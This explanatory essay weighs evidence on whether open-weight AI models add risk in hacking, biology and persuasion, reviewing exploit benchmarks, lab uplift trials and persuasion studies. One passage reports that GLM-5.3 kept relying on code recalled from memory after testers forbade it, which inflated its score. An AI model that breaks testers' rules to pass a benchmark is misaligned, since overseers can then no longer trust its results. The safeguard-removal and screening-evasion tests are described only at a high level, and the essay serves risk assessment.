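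The Japanese result also came close to being badly wrong. On its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points, below the 2.80 scored by its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Because the newer model had done worse than the older one, the institute's staff checked the records and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings in the software that passes the model its tasks and its own earlier reasoning, then ran the test again. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. The staff can't tell which setting mattered most. If they had published the first score, it would have looked like official evidence that the capability had not spread, even though their own software had caused the low score. An error that only halved the score would have been much easier to miss.

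ExploitBench also covers only one part of an attack, because it starts from a known flaw. The Japanese institute adds that the test runs the browser's engine without the protections that surround it in a real browser.

Irregular tested what models can do after breaking into a network, using scenarios based on real incidents. A model has to choose a route through the network, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks but never finished ten of the 13 scenarios, so its average success rate is at most 23% (3/13). Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on this benchmark, so it is probably still ahead if Irregular used the same scenarios for both. AsiaOne also reported that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

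In separate tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Pogorelec, the model had used code reconstructed from memory in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. This wasn't forbidden at first, but the model repeatedly did it even after the researchers forbade it. An attacker wouldn't care about the broken rule, but the high score would still overstate how well the model finds real flaws. Comparing code with a remembered original can reveal a planted flaw, but not an undiscovered one that was already in the original.

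Epoch AI's trial comes closest to a real attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only what was public when each came out. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Unlike the Japanese test, this one included the browser's protections, which the model got around with the help of a second, unpublished flaw that Mozilla has since fixed. None of the companies through which the researchers used the model had a safeguard that stopped them.

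The attacks cost about $1,000 each, but Epoch AI had spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic practice environment. That is roughly $17,000 for each of the six releases, which is affordable for a criminal group but probably not for a curious teenager. Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on Google's Chrome without producing a working attack. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

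Each tester has some stake in the results. Z.ai benefits when its model scores well, which may be why its admission that GLM-5.3 was far behind Mythos 5 at exploitation is so believable. Anthropic sells competing closed models and had argued for restricting access, so a capable Chinese model with weak safeguards supports its argument. But it gains nothing commercially by reporting that a free model nearly matches the one it had kept for selected partners. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also controls exports of American technology to China. A small gap between American and Chinese models would suggest that the controls are failing, and a large gap would suggest that they are working. It is hard to guess which result the department would prefer. Irregular sells AI model testing, and alarming results give customers a reason to buy it.

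Epoch AI sells no model, but a research group gets far more attention for a working attack on Firefox than for a failed one on Chrome, and Epoch reported both. The Japanese institute was perhaps in the most awkward position, because on 2 October it had reported that advanced exploit-building had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. That report covered GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had been out for weeks. Four weeks later the institute published numbers that overturned that conclusion, which is a good reason to trust them.

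### Five quiet weeks

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, not whether anyone does harm with it. Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October that an open-weight Mythos would have been more or less fine. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about five weeks without much visible damage. He thought that if Mythos had leaked in April, there would have been more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a sudden jump.

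He also argued that people who warned about open weights had in effect predicted new and substantial harm, and that the evidence would soon show whether they were right. Lambert later collected some of their statements. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", and Anthropic had warned that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe".

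How much should five quiet weeks count against them? It depends on what they predicted. One can put it as a change in the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of quiet if the warning is right ÷ chance of quiet if it is wrong)

Suppose someone gives the warning a 50% chance of being right, and thinks the chance of a visible disaster within five weeks is 90% if it is right and 1% if it is wrong. Five weeks without a disaster then multiply the odds that the warning is right by 0.10/0.99, which lowers its probability from 50% to about 9%. If a correct warning would mean only a 30% chance of disaster that soon, the factor is 0.70/0.99 and the probability falls to 41%. The five quiet weeks were therefore strong evidence against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but very weak evidence against predictions that harm would build up over a year.

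There would probably be a delay between the release of GLM-5.3 and the first visible attack. A gang has to set up the model, work out how to use it, choose victims and get into their networks, and the victims may not notice for weeks or months. If preparation took four weeks and discovery another eight, nobody would see the first attack with GLM-5.3 before late November. Even without any delay, five weeks is a short time to observe rare events. If disasters happen at random, five weeks without one is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 31 a year.

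Smaller attacks would be easier to overlook. Suppose 400 serious attacks become public in an ordinary month. Chance alone would move that number up or down by about 20. If open-weight models caused 20 more attacks every month, the increase would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation, even though it would mean 240 more victims a year. Many victims also keep quiet, which lowers the count further. Joshua Saxe expects something like this in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that no single task holds back most criminal hacking, but that private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. Gangs would then carry out more of their usual attacks, and there would be no new type of attack to cite as proof.

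Attribution may be the biggest problem. When criminals use a closed model, its developer can read the records and publish a report, as Anthropic has done more than once. Nobody receives the records of a model that runs on the attacker's own machines. Public reports of AI-assisted attacks will therefore overrepresent closed models, whichever kind attackers prefer. In one exception mentioned by the Japanese institute, attackers reportedly installed an open-weight model in a cloud account they had hijacked. Somebody else was paying for the computers, so the high running costs that Lambert counted on in April would not have stopped them.

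Lambert's argument is probably weakest where it uses the calm in September to doubt that restricting Mythos Preview in April was necessary. Defenders had nearly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and in that time Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If they fixed a fair share of the dangerous ones, that software was safer when GLM-5.3 came out than it would have been if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. The restriction may therefore be partly responsible for the calm. Nobody knows how much it contributed, because finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and attackers might never have targeted many of the 10,000.

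But these excuses only work for so long. Each explains why harm might be invisible for a while, and together they could explain its absence indefinitely. No data could disprove the claim that harm "could be severe", because it gives no date or size. People who expect disaster from open-weight models should say roughly how much harm they expect and by when. If models at this level are freely available for a year and cybercrime losses stay on their old path, the prediction of disaster will have failed, even if there are still reasons why attacks are hard to count.

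### Black October

In the second half of October, many critical vulnerabilities were disclosed in quick succession, including one nicknamed PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a platform where companies keep their code. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were strained. By 30 October, Lambert was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the software industry works, and he gave more credit to some of the people who had warned of it.

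The October wave of disclosures is not by itself evidence that open weights have helped attackers. A disclosure usually means that a defender found a flaw and reported it. Disclosures go up when software gets worse, but also when more people search it with better tools. Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities was already far above its 2025 level in April and May, three months before GLM-5.3 existed. The October wave could therefore come from Glasswing's work becoming public, from companies using other closed models, or from defenders using GLM-5.3.

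The wave of disclosures also gives attackers an opportunity, because every published fix hints at the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's trial showed that GLM-5.3 could turn a published fix into an attack before users had the update. The disclosures can therefore make software more dangerous for a week or two in October, particularly for organisations that are slow to update, before making it safer by Christmas.

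The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which became public on 29 October, shows that a single high-profile attack may prove little about open-weight models. Lambert himself warned against reading much into it, because the crypto industry has a long history of break-ins. The Record reported in November 2026 that the FBI blamed North Korea, and Futurism's account that month of Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews. North Korean hackers were stealing from exchanges long before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and some of the preparation for this theft may well have started before the model's release. The theft would count as harm from open weights only if investigators showed that the attackers used an open-weight model and would have failed or taken longer without it.

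Security agencies keep lists of flaws that attackers have used, which would be more informative than counts of disclosures. If open-weight models are helping attackers in the way Epoch AI's trial suggests, the time between a published fix and the first attack should have shortened since the end of August. It should have shortened most in open-source software, where anyone can read the fix, and less in programs whose code is secret. More skilled attackers, or more people looking for flaws, would not obviously produce that pattern.

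## Biology evidence and the internet comparison

A tester can check whether a cyberattack works by running it on a copy of the target. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use written plans, difficult questions and laboratory work with harmless materials. The results bear on one of the most common claims about availability, that a model can't add much danger in biology because the information is already online.

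### What "already online" assumes

The argument needs three premises:

1. The facts an attacker would need are public.
2. A novice can find those facts and put them together.
3. Facts are what novices lack.

If all three are true, anyone patient enough to search the internet could already do the dangerous thing, and a chatbot would only reduce the amount they have to read.

The facts are largely public, since scientists publish their methods so that others can repeat them. But Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that laboratories also rely on know-how that nobody has written into a protocol.

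It is less clear that novices can find the facts and put them together. The web is full of contradictory advice, and a beginner may not be able to tell which of it is right. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, and even virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, according to Ho and Berg's (2025) review of developers' biology tests for Epoch AI. The test's designers chose questions that a web search wouldn't answer, so the low score shows only that some practical knowledge is missing from the web, not that most useful biology is.

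The weakest premise is that a lack of facts is what holds beginners back. People who say "it's already online" to reassure others seldom believe that thousands of beginners could make a dangerous virus if they wanted to, usually because they think the laboratory work is too hard. They may be right, but that is a different argument from saying the information is online, and a model might help with the laboratory work too.

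Besides facts, a novice needs to troubleshoot, which means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. A novice also needs hands-on skill, which people mostly acquire by practice. Biologists often call both "tacit knowledge", which causes some confusion. A search engine supplies facts. A model can also troubleshoot, because a user can describe a failed experiment or upload a photo of it and ask what to try next. Neither can do the physical lab work. How much a model adds to the internet therefore depends heavily on how much of a novice's difficulty is troubleshooting.

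### Plans on paper

In one of the first trials, published in January 2024, the think tank RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with a language model and those written with the internet alone. OpenAI published another trial that month, which tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

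Anthropic found a much bigger difference a year later. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes a trial in which groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only group's score. Every participant still made critical errors.

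Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and switched them on as a precaution. That was sensible, because the groups were too small to show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8. If the ± 13 points that Anthropic reports for both groups is a standard deviation, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.6.

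The upper threshold is harder to defend. Ho and Berg point out that five times the internet group's 25% would be 125%. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would have required a score of 105% if it means 80 percentage points. Unless scores could exceed 100%, no model could have produced a result that counted as clearly dangerous. The five-times threshold could be reached only if the internet group scored 20% or less.

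The trial also can't show whether other companies' models already gave people the same help. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of an index of seven developers, credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody knew how well people would have done on Anthropic's task with it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

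None of these trials tested whether anyone could carry out a plan. Earlier laboratory studies were very small. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and basic tasks, and saw no benefit from Claude. This was mainly because everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, which Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Both groups had four hours of training in using such models.

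Participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but didn't give them protocols or tell them which materials to use. The five tasks used a harmless virus to imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

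Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The experts and practised forecasters surveyed beforehand had expected 27% and 12%.

This result complicates both sides of the argument. In the control group, 93% failed despite having the whole internet, a free laboratory and about 150 hours, so the material online had not made the capability available to them. Adding the best models of mid-2025 didn't visibly change that.

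### Room for a real effect

The trial doesn't show that the models had no effect. With so few completions, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, AI would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to

6.6% × 2.62 ≈ 17%

Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and a trial of this size would probably have detected that difference. Hong and colleagues estimate that, at the rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance would take more than 300 people in each group.

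The results showed signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success rates was statistically significant (P = 0.025). This is modest evidence because the researchers tested four tasks separately. If the tests were independent, at least one would reach that level by luck about 10% of the time. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than the control group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

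Help with one task may barely change the number of people who complete them all. If AI makes people 1.25 times as likely to succeed at growing cells and has no effect on the later tasks, the expected number who complete all the tasks, out of 77 people, rises from about five to about six.

The trial's conditions could also have made the models look less useful than they would be to a real attacker. One of the organisers, writing for METR (2026), notes that many participants may have been slow to learn to use AI well, and that 40% never uploaded an image. An attacker might be more persistent and have more than eight weeks. But attackers would have to find their own laboratory and materials, which Active Site provided.

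The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, helped pay for the trial and advised on its design. But the Forum had no authority over how Active Site ran the trial, and the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began. That makes it unlikely that anyone chose the measure to get a reassuring result.

Even a large effect on novices wouldn't increase the danger in proportion. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

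### What stopped the novices

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis for SecureBio and RAND, examines the trial participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. The conversations suggest an alternative to the conclusion some people drew from the trial, that hands-on skill protects the world from novices with or without AI.

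In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer, before starting any practical work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 finished the task, so it looked as though the other 44 had failed in the practical work.

But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, including wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That leaves 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of them did, which is a success rate of 41% rather than the 21% calculated from the 56. The models often gave wrong advice on this choice, and participants didn't know enough to notice.

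The 41% probably overestimates how well ordinary novices would do with good advice. People who got the choice right may also have been more careful or more talented at everything else. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed later anyway. Still, just over half of the people who got as far as ordering materials made a mistake that better advice could have prevented.

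This makes hands-on skill a less dependable barrier, because models are getting better at giving such advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and coped better with badly written questions. They expect that new trials could find more uplift. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), scientists at SecureBio warn more generally against treating laboratory inexperience as a security strategy. The control group's 6.6% completion rate suggests that inexperience is still a considerable obstacle, but its 55% success rate at growing cells was much higher than the researchers had expected for a skill that people usually learn from a mentor.

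### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, found a much clearer benefit. It tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks that people can do entirely on a computer ("in silico") and that involve knowledge that can help or harm ("dual-use"). Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI.

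The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. That number is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference a little. If novices without AI get 5% of answers right, then

odds without AI = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

odds with AI = 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.219

accuracy with AI = 0.219 / 1.219 ≈ 18%

so accuracy rose about three and a half times. That is still a very large effect, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is nowhere near 1. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean that the novices had become better virologists.

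In most of the comparisons, the models did better alone than novices did with them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models averaged 49% and the novices using them averaged 25%. People sometimes distrusted a right answer or asked a poor question. This is one reason a model's own score is a bad substitute for a trial with people.

One of the eight task sets is especially relevant to the argument that everything is online. For a long virology task, the researchers gave both groups the published paper on which it was based. The AI advantage disappeared, and the internet group scored slightly higher, 58% to 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper changed the task from finding literature to reading it. If so, much of what AI adds to a task like this is finding the right source, which the argument assumes a novice can do without AI. This evidence is weak, though,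 because the participants' instructions were accidentally missing a section and the models sometimes refused to help.

About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Some may have had trouble without saying so, but the finding suggests that these mid-2025 models gave ordinary users much of the help that the study measured.

### Why the two trials disagree

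Differences between models can't explain why the two studies disagree, since both used mostly the same models, from mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares their results and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is probably right, but other differences between the studies also matter.

Someone who answers 18 of 100 separate questions correctly gets credit for all 18, but a laboratory participant who did two of the core tasks perfectly and failed the third counted as a failure. A written answer is also graded immediately, whereas bad advice in the laboratory can waste days before anyone notices, and a beginner may blame their own technique rather than the advice.

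Both groups in the laboratory trial also rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text can't. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group's confidence in the models fell, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Novices may be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology could benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this pattern in the cell-growing task, but nearly all their participants had very little experience, so the study could hardly have detected it. A laboratory trial with biology graduates would be more informative, and its results would probably be more worrying.

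### A web search with AI in it

An "internet only" condition used to match what people without a chatbot did. By 2025 it was artificial, because ordinary search engines had started to put AI-written answers above their results. Active Site had to block AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, and even then 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search setting that leaves out AI answers. Neither method can remove web pages written with a chatbot.

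The chatbot's measured benefit is smaller if the search results it is compared with include AI answers. Suppose novices succeed at a task 5% of the time using search without AI answers, 12% using ordinary search, which includes them, and 17% using the best chatbot. The chatbot then adds 12 percentage points to search without AI, but only 5 to ordinary search. As search engines improve, the 5-point gain could shrink towards zero even as novices become more capable. A headline saying that AI adds nothing to the internet would then be true but very misleading, because the search results would already include AI's help.

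Blocking AI gives a pre-AI baseline, so the result can be compared with older trials. To test an availability claim, a trial would also need a third group with access to the best open-weight model. According to METR's account, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, most of it fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. But a third group would need its own participants, and the trial was already too small with two groups.

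### OpenAI's comparison with its rivals

In August 2025, OpenAI supported its availability claim for gpt-oss by testing only models, with no human participants, although its threshold for High capability concerns help to novices. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the tests, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They compared the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could make with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that had its refusals removed, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

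| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
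| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Similar | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek with web browsing |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so the comparison with o3 supports the conclusion that gpt-oss was below it too. The comparison doesn't show that the capability was already widely available, because the public could use o3 only with its safeguards. OpenAI relied on comparisons with rival open-weight models for that evidence.

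The rival models got no extra training and mostly no comparable tools. This makes them look weaker than they are, so it does little to weaken a claim that the capability is already available. Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and letting it browse the web. Wallace and colleagues worked around the rivals' refusals where necessary, and used Perplexity's research tool, apparently based on a DeepSeek model, to approximate what browsing would add.

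But unequal effort can't explain the troubleshooting result, because gpt-oss was also significantly better than its rivals on that test before the extra training. OpenAI built the test from procedures that biologists with doctorates had used themselves and that weren't available online, and it focused on the physical steps that often go wrong. Of all the tests in the study, it probably comes closest to measuring what a novice can't get from a search engine. OpenAI accurately stated that another open-weight model scored "at or near" gpt-oss on most tests, but troubleshooting, arguably the most important test, was the exception.

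It is hard to say how much the exception mattered. The test had only 52 procedures, and a model that troubleshoots better in a written test might still not help a novice get further in the laboratory. The outside evidence was also limited, because SecureBio compared gpt-oss with only one of the three open-weight rivals. The other two came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. Overall, the study provides reasonable evidence that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. A small trial in which novices used either gpt-oss or DeepSeek would have tested that claim much more directly, though it could have detected only a large difference.

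### GPT-6.2 Astra and the models before it

SecureBio has since tested several of OpenAI's closed models before their release, so changes can be tracked from one model to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, found "mixed changes" and no clear jump in biological ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It did slightly better on a test about human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. On a test of evading the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders, it scored 69.8% without safeguards, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

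The three-point gain in virology may not reflect a real improvement. SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same underlying model but different safeguards, and their scores ranged from about 59% to 62%. The scores exclude questions that a model refused to answer, so they measure what it can do when it answers, not how much help an ordinary user would get.

A small change from the previous model offers little reassurance when earlier models already scored far above human experts on these tests. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every expert score on its knowledge tests. In SecureBio's chart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra in virology, but it is also closed, so its score doesn't show that the public can get dangerous help from it.

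SecureBio considered its finding about safeguards the most important. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without its usual filters, refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA-order test. Earlier OpenAI models tested the same way had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this at the end of October, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request even without the filters. The variants with the full set of safeguards had refused every request throughout. Within a few weeks, somebody who disabled the filters would have gone from getting help with nearly every request in that test to getting help with none, although the model was no less capable.

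## Persuasion evidence and the human comparison

Few people could build a working browser exploit or grow a virus without help, but almost everyone has changed somebody's mind, and preachers, advertisers and propagandists did it long before chatbots. A developer could therefore truthfully say, in some sense, that others can "already do this", however persuasive its model is. Nobody can test that claim until whoever makes it specifies how many people change their minds, by how much, for how long and at what cost, and picks a baseline. The baseline could be a leaflet, a canvasser, a champion debater or a whole election campaign, and the choice makes a large difference to the result.

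### From strangers to world champions

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford compared the persuasiveness of AI models with several human baselines in four experiments with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it in a text chat for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

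| Human persuaders | How far they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online survey panel | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best of 1,154 panel members, chosen in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who came back for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models moved people by about 13 points, nearly three times as far as the random panel members did, but only about 1.4 times as far as the coached debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent weeks preparing and could win £1,000.

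The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). That result would have passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, but nobody had set the margin beforehand. Nobody who wanted to persuade people would limit a model this way, though. The human baseline may also have been too weak, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting, whereas a real campaign could give its staff prepared answers to paste.

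For text conversations, this study is evidence against a developer's claim that people can already do what its model does, since skilled and well-paid people were less persuasive than the models. It is much better evidence that other companies' models can already do it, because the six models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. All six are closed, though, and evidence that a rival's model argues well about British policy doesn't show that it would promote a false claim on request, because equally capable closed models can differ in what they will argue for. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading models with their standard safeguards could increase people's belief in conspiracy theories when told to, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused.

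In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children tried to get participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. They raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. This shows that the models' advantage extends beyond survey answers to decisions about real money, but giving away a few pence of a bonus is very different from losing one's savings to a fraudster.

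The size of AI's lead also depends on when it is measured. In September 2026, the researchers went back to the participants, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI was still ahead, but by 1.5 points. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The immediate effect matters most to a campaign in its last week, while the later figures are more relevant to one that hopes to change a country's politics over years.

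### The price of a changed mind

A campaign manager probably cares less about how persuasive one conversation is than about the cost of each additional supporter. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared two Claude models of the time with persuasive videos, including real campaign adverts. Among people who had agreed to pay attention, neither the chatbots nor the videos were clearly more persuasive. One experiment tested support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The chatbot and a video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. These points count people who became supporters, whereas the points in the table above measure movement along a scale.

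Outside an experiment, somebody first has to get voters' attention. Chen and colleagues bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents to run the model. If one in 20 of those people became a lasting supporter, the cost was

$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74 per supporter

Recruiting people through Prolific, a site that pays survey participants, brought this down to $48. For comparison, an unskippable YouTube advert cost about 5 cents per viewing. But somebody waiting for another video to start pays less attention than a survey participant, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the advert's effect would survive in real life. The median guess was 14%, and the guesses ranged from 1% to 60%. Because real campaigns often have very small effects, Chen and colleagues used the lowest guess:

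$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100 per supporter

With the median guess, the cost would be only about $7. They also assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect outside the survey, though they acknowledge that this may flatter it. Different assumptions and measures lead to opposite conclusions:

| Measure | Chatbot | Video advert | Which looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rise in support among attentive people | About 13 points | About 13 points | Neither |
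| Cost per supporter if adverts keep 1% of their effect and chatbots keep all of it | $48–74 | $100 | Chatbot |
| Cost per supporter if adverts keep 14% and chatbots keep all of it | $48–74 | $7 | Advert |
| Cost per supporter if both keep 14% | $340–530 | $7 | Advert |
| Supporters gained per million people shown the advert or the invitation to chat | About 440 | 500 at 1%, or 7,000 at 14% | Advert |

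The comparison of $48–74 with $100 is the result people quote, but it is weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper because it treats the two methods very unequally. A developer could cite the same study to argue that ordinary advertising already does everything its model can do, or a critic could cite it to argue that the model cuts the cost of persuasion by up to half.

Running the model accounts for only about $1 of the $74, and nearly all the rest pays for attention. Making the model free would save very little, while making it twice as persuasive would halve the cost to $37. Running a chatbot conversation is much cheaper than paying a person to have one. The canvassers in the British experiments earned £140 an hour, so 14 minutes of their time cost about £33. Even at the £12 an hour paid to ordinary panel members, a conversation would cost £2.80, more than 50 times as much as running the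 chatbot. AI has made one-to-one argument very cheap, but it is much less certain that it has made political persuasion cheap, because campaigns already had adverts.

### A small open model and its helper

None of this shows whether people can get the same persuasive power from an open-weight model. The best evidence on that is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), an earlier study by the AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain across 707 political issues.

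Conversation was more persuasive than a static message such as a leaflet, which is therefore an easy baseline to beat. GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word argument, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Tailoring the argument to the person, a long-standing worry, added less than one point. Telling the model to use plenty of facts helped more, but the most persuasive set-ups also produced more false statements. Nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the set-up that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive.

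If size matters so little, a small open model might be enough to persuade people. Llama-3.1-8B, which can run on a laptop, moved people by about 6 points. After extra work to make it more persuasive, it moved them by about 9 points, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that people with limited computing power could potentially build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on closed models.

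This is weaker evidence of availability than it looks, because the laptop model's gain depended on a closed model that OpenAI could have withdrawn. Training Llama itself on thousands of successful conversations made no clear difference. The improvement came from a second model, a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's own service on 56,283 conversations, which chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. An open-weight model might choose replies just as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

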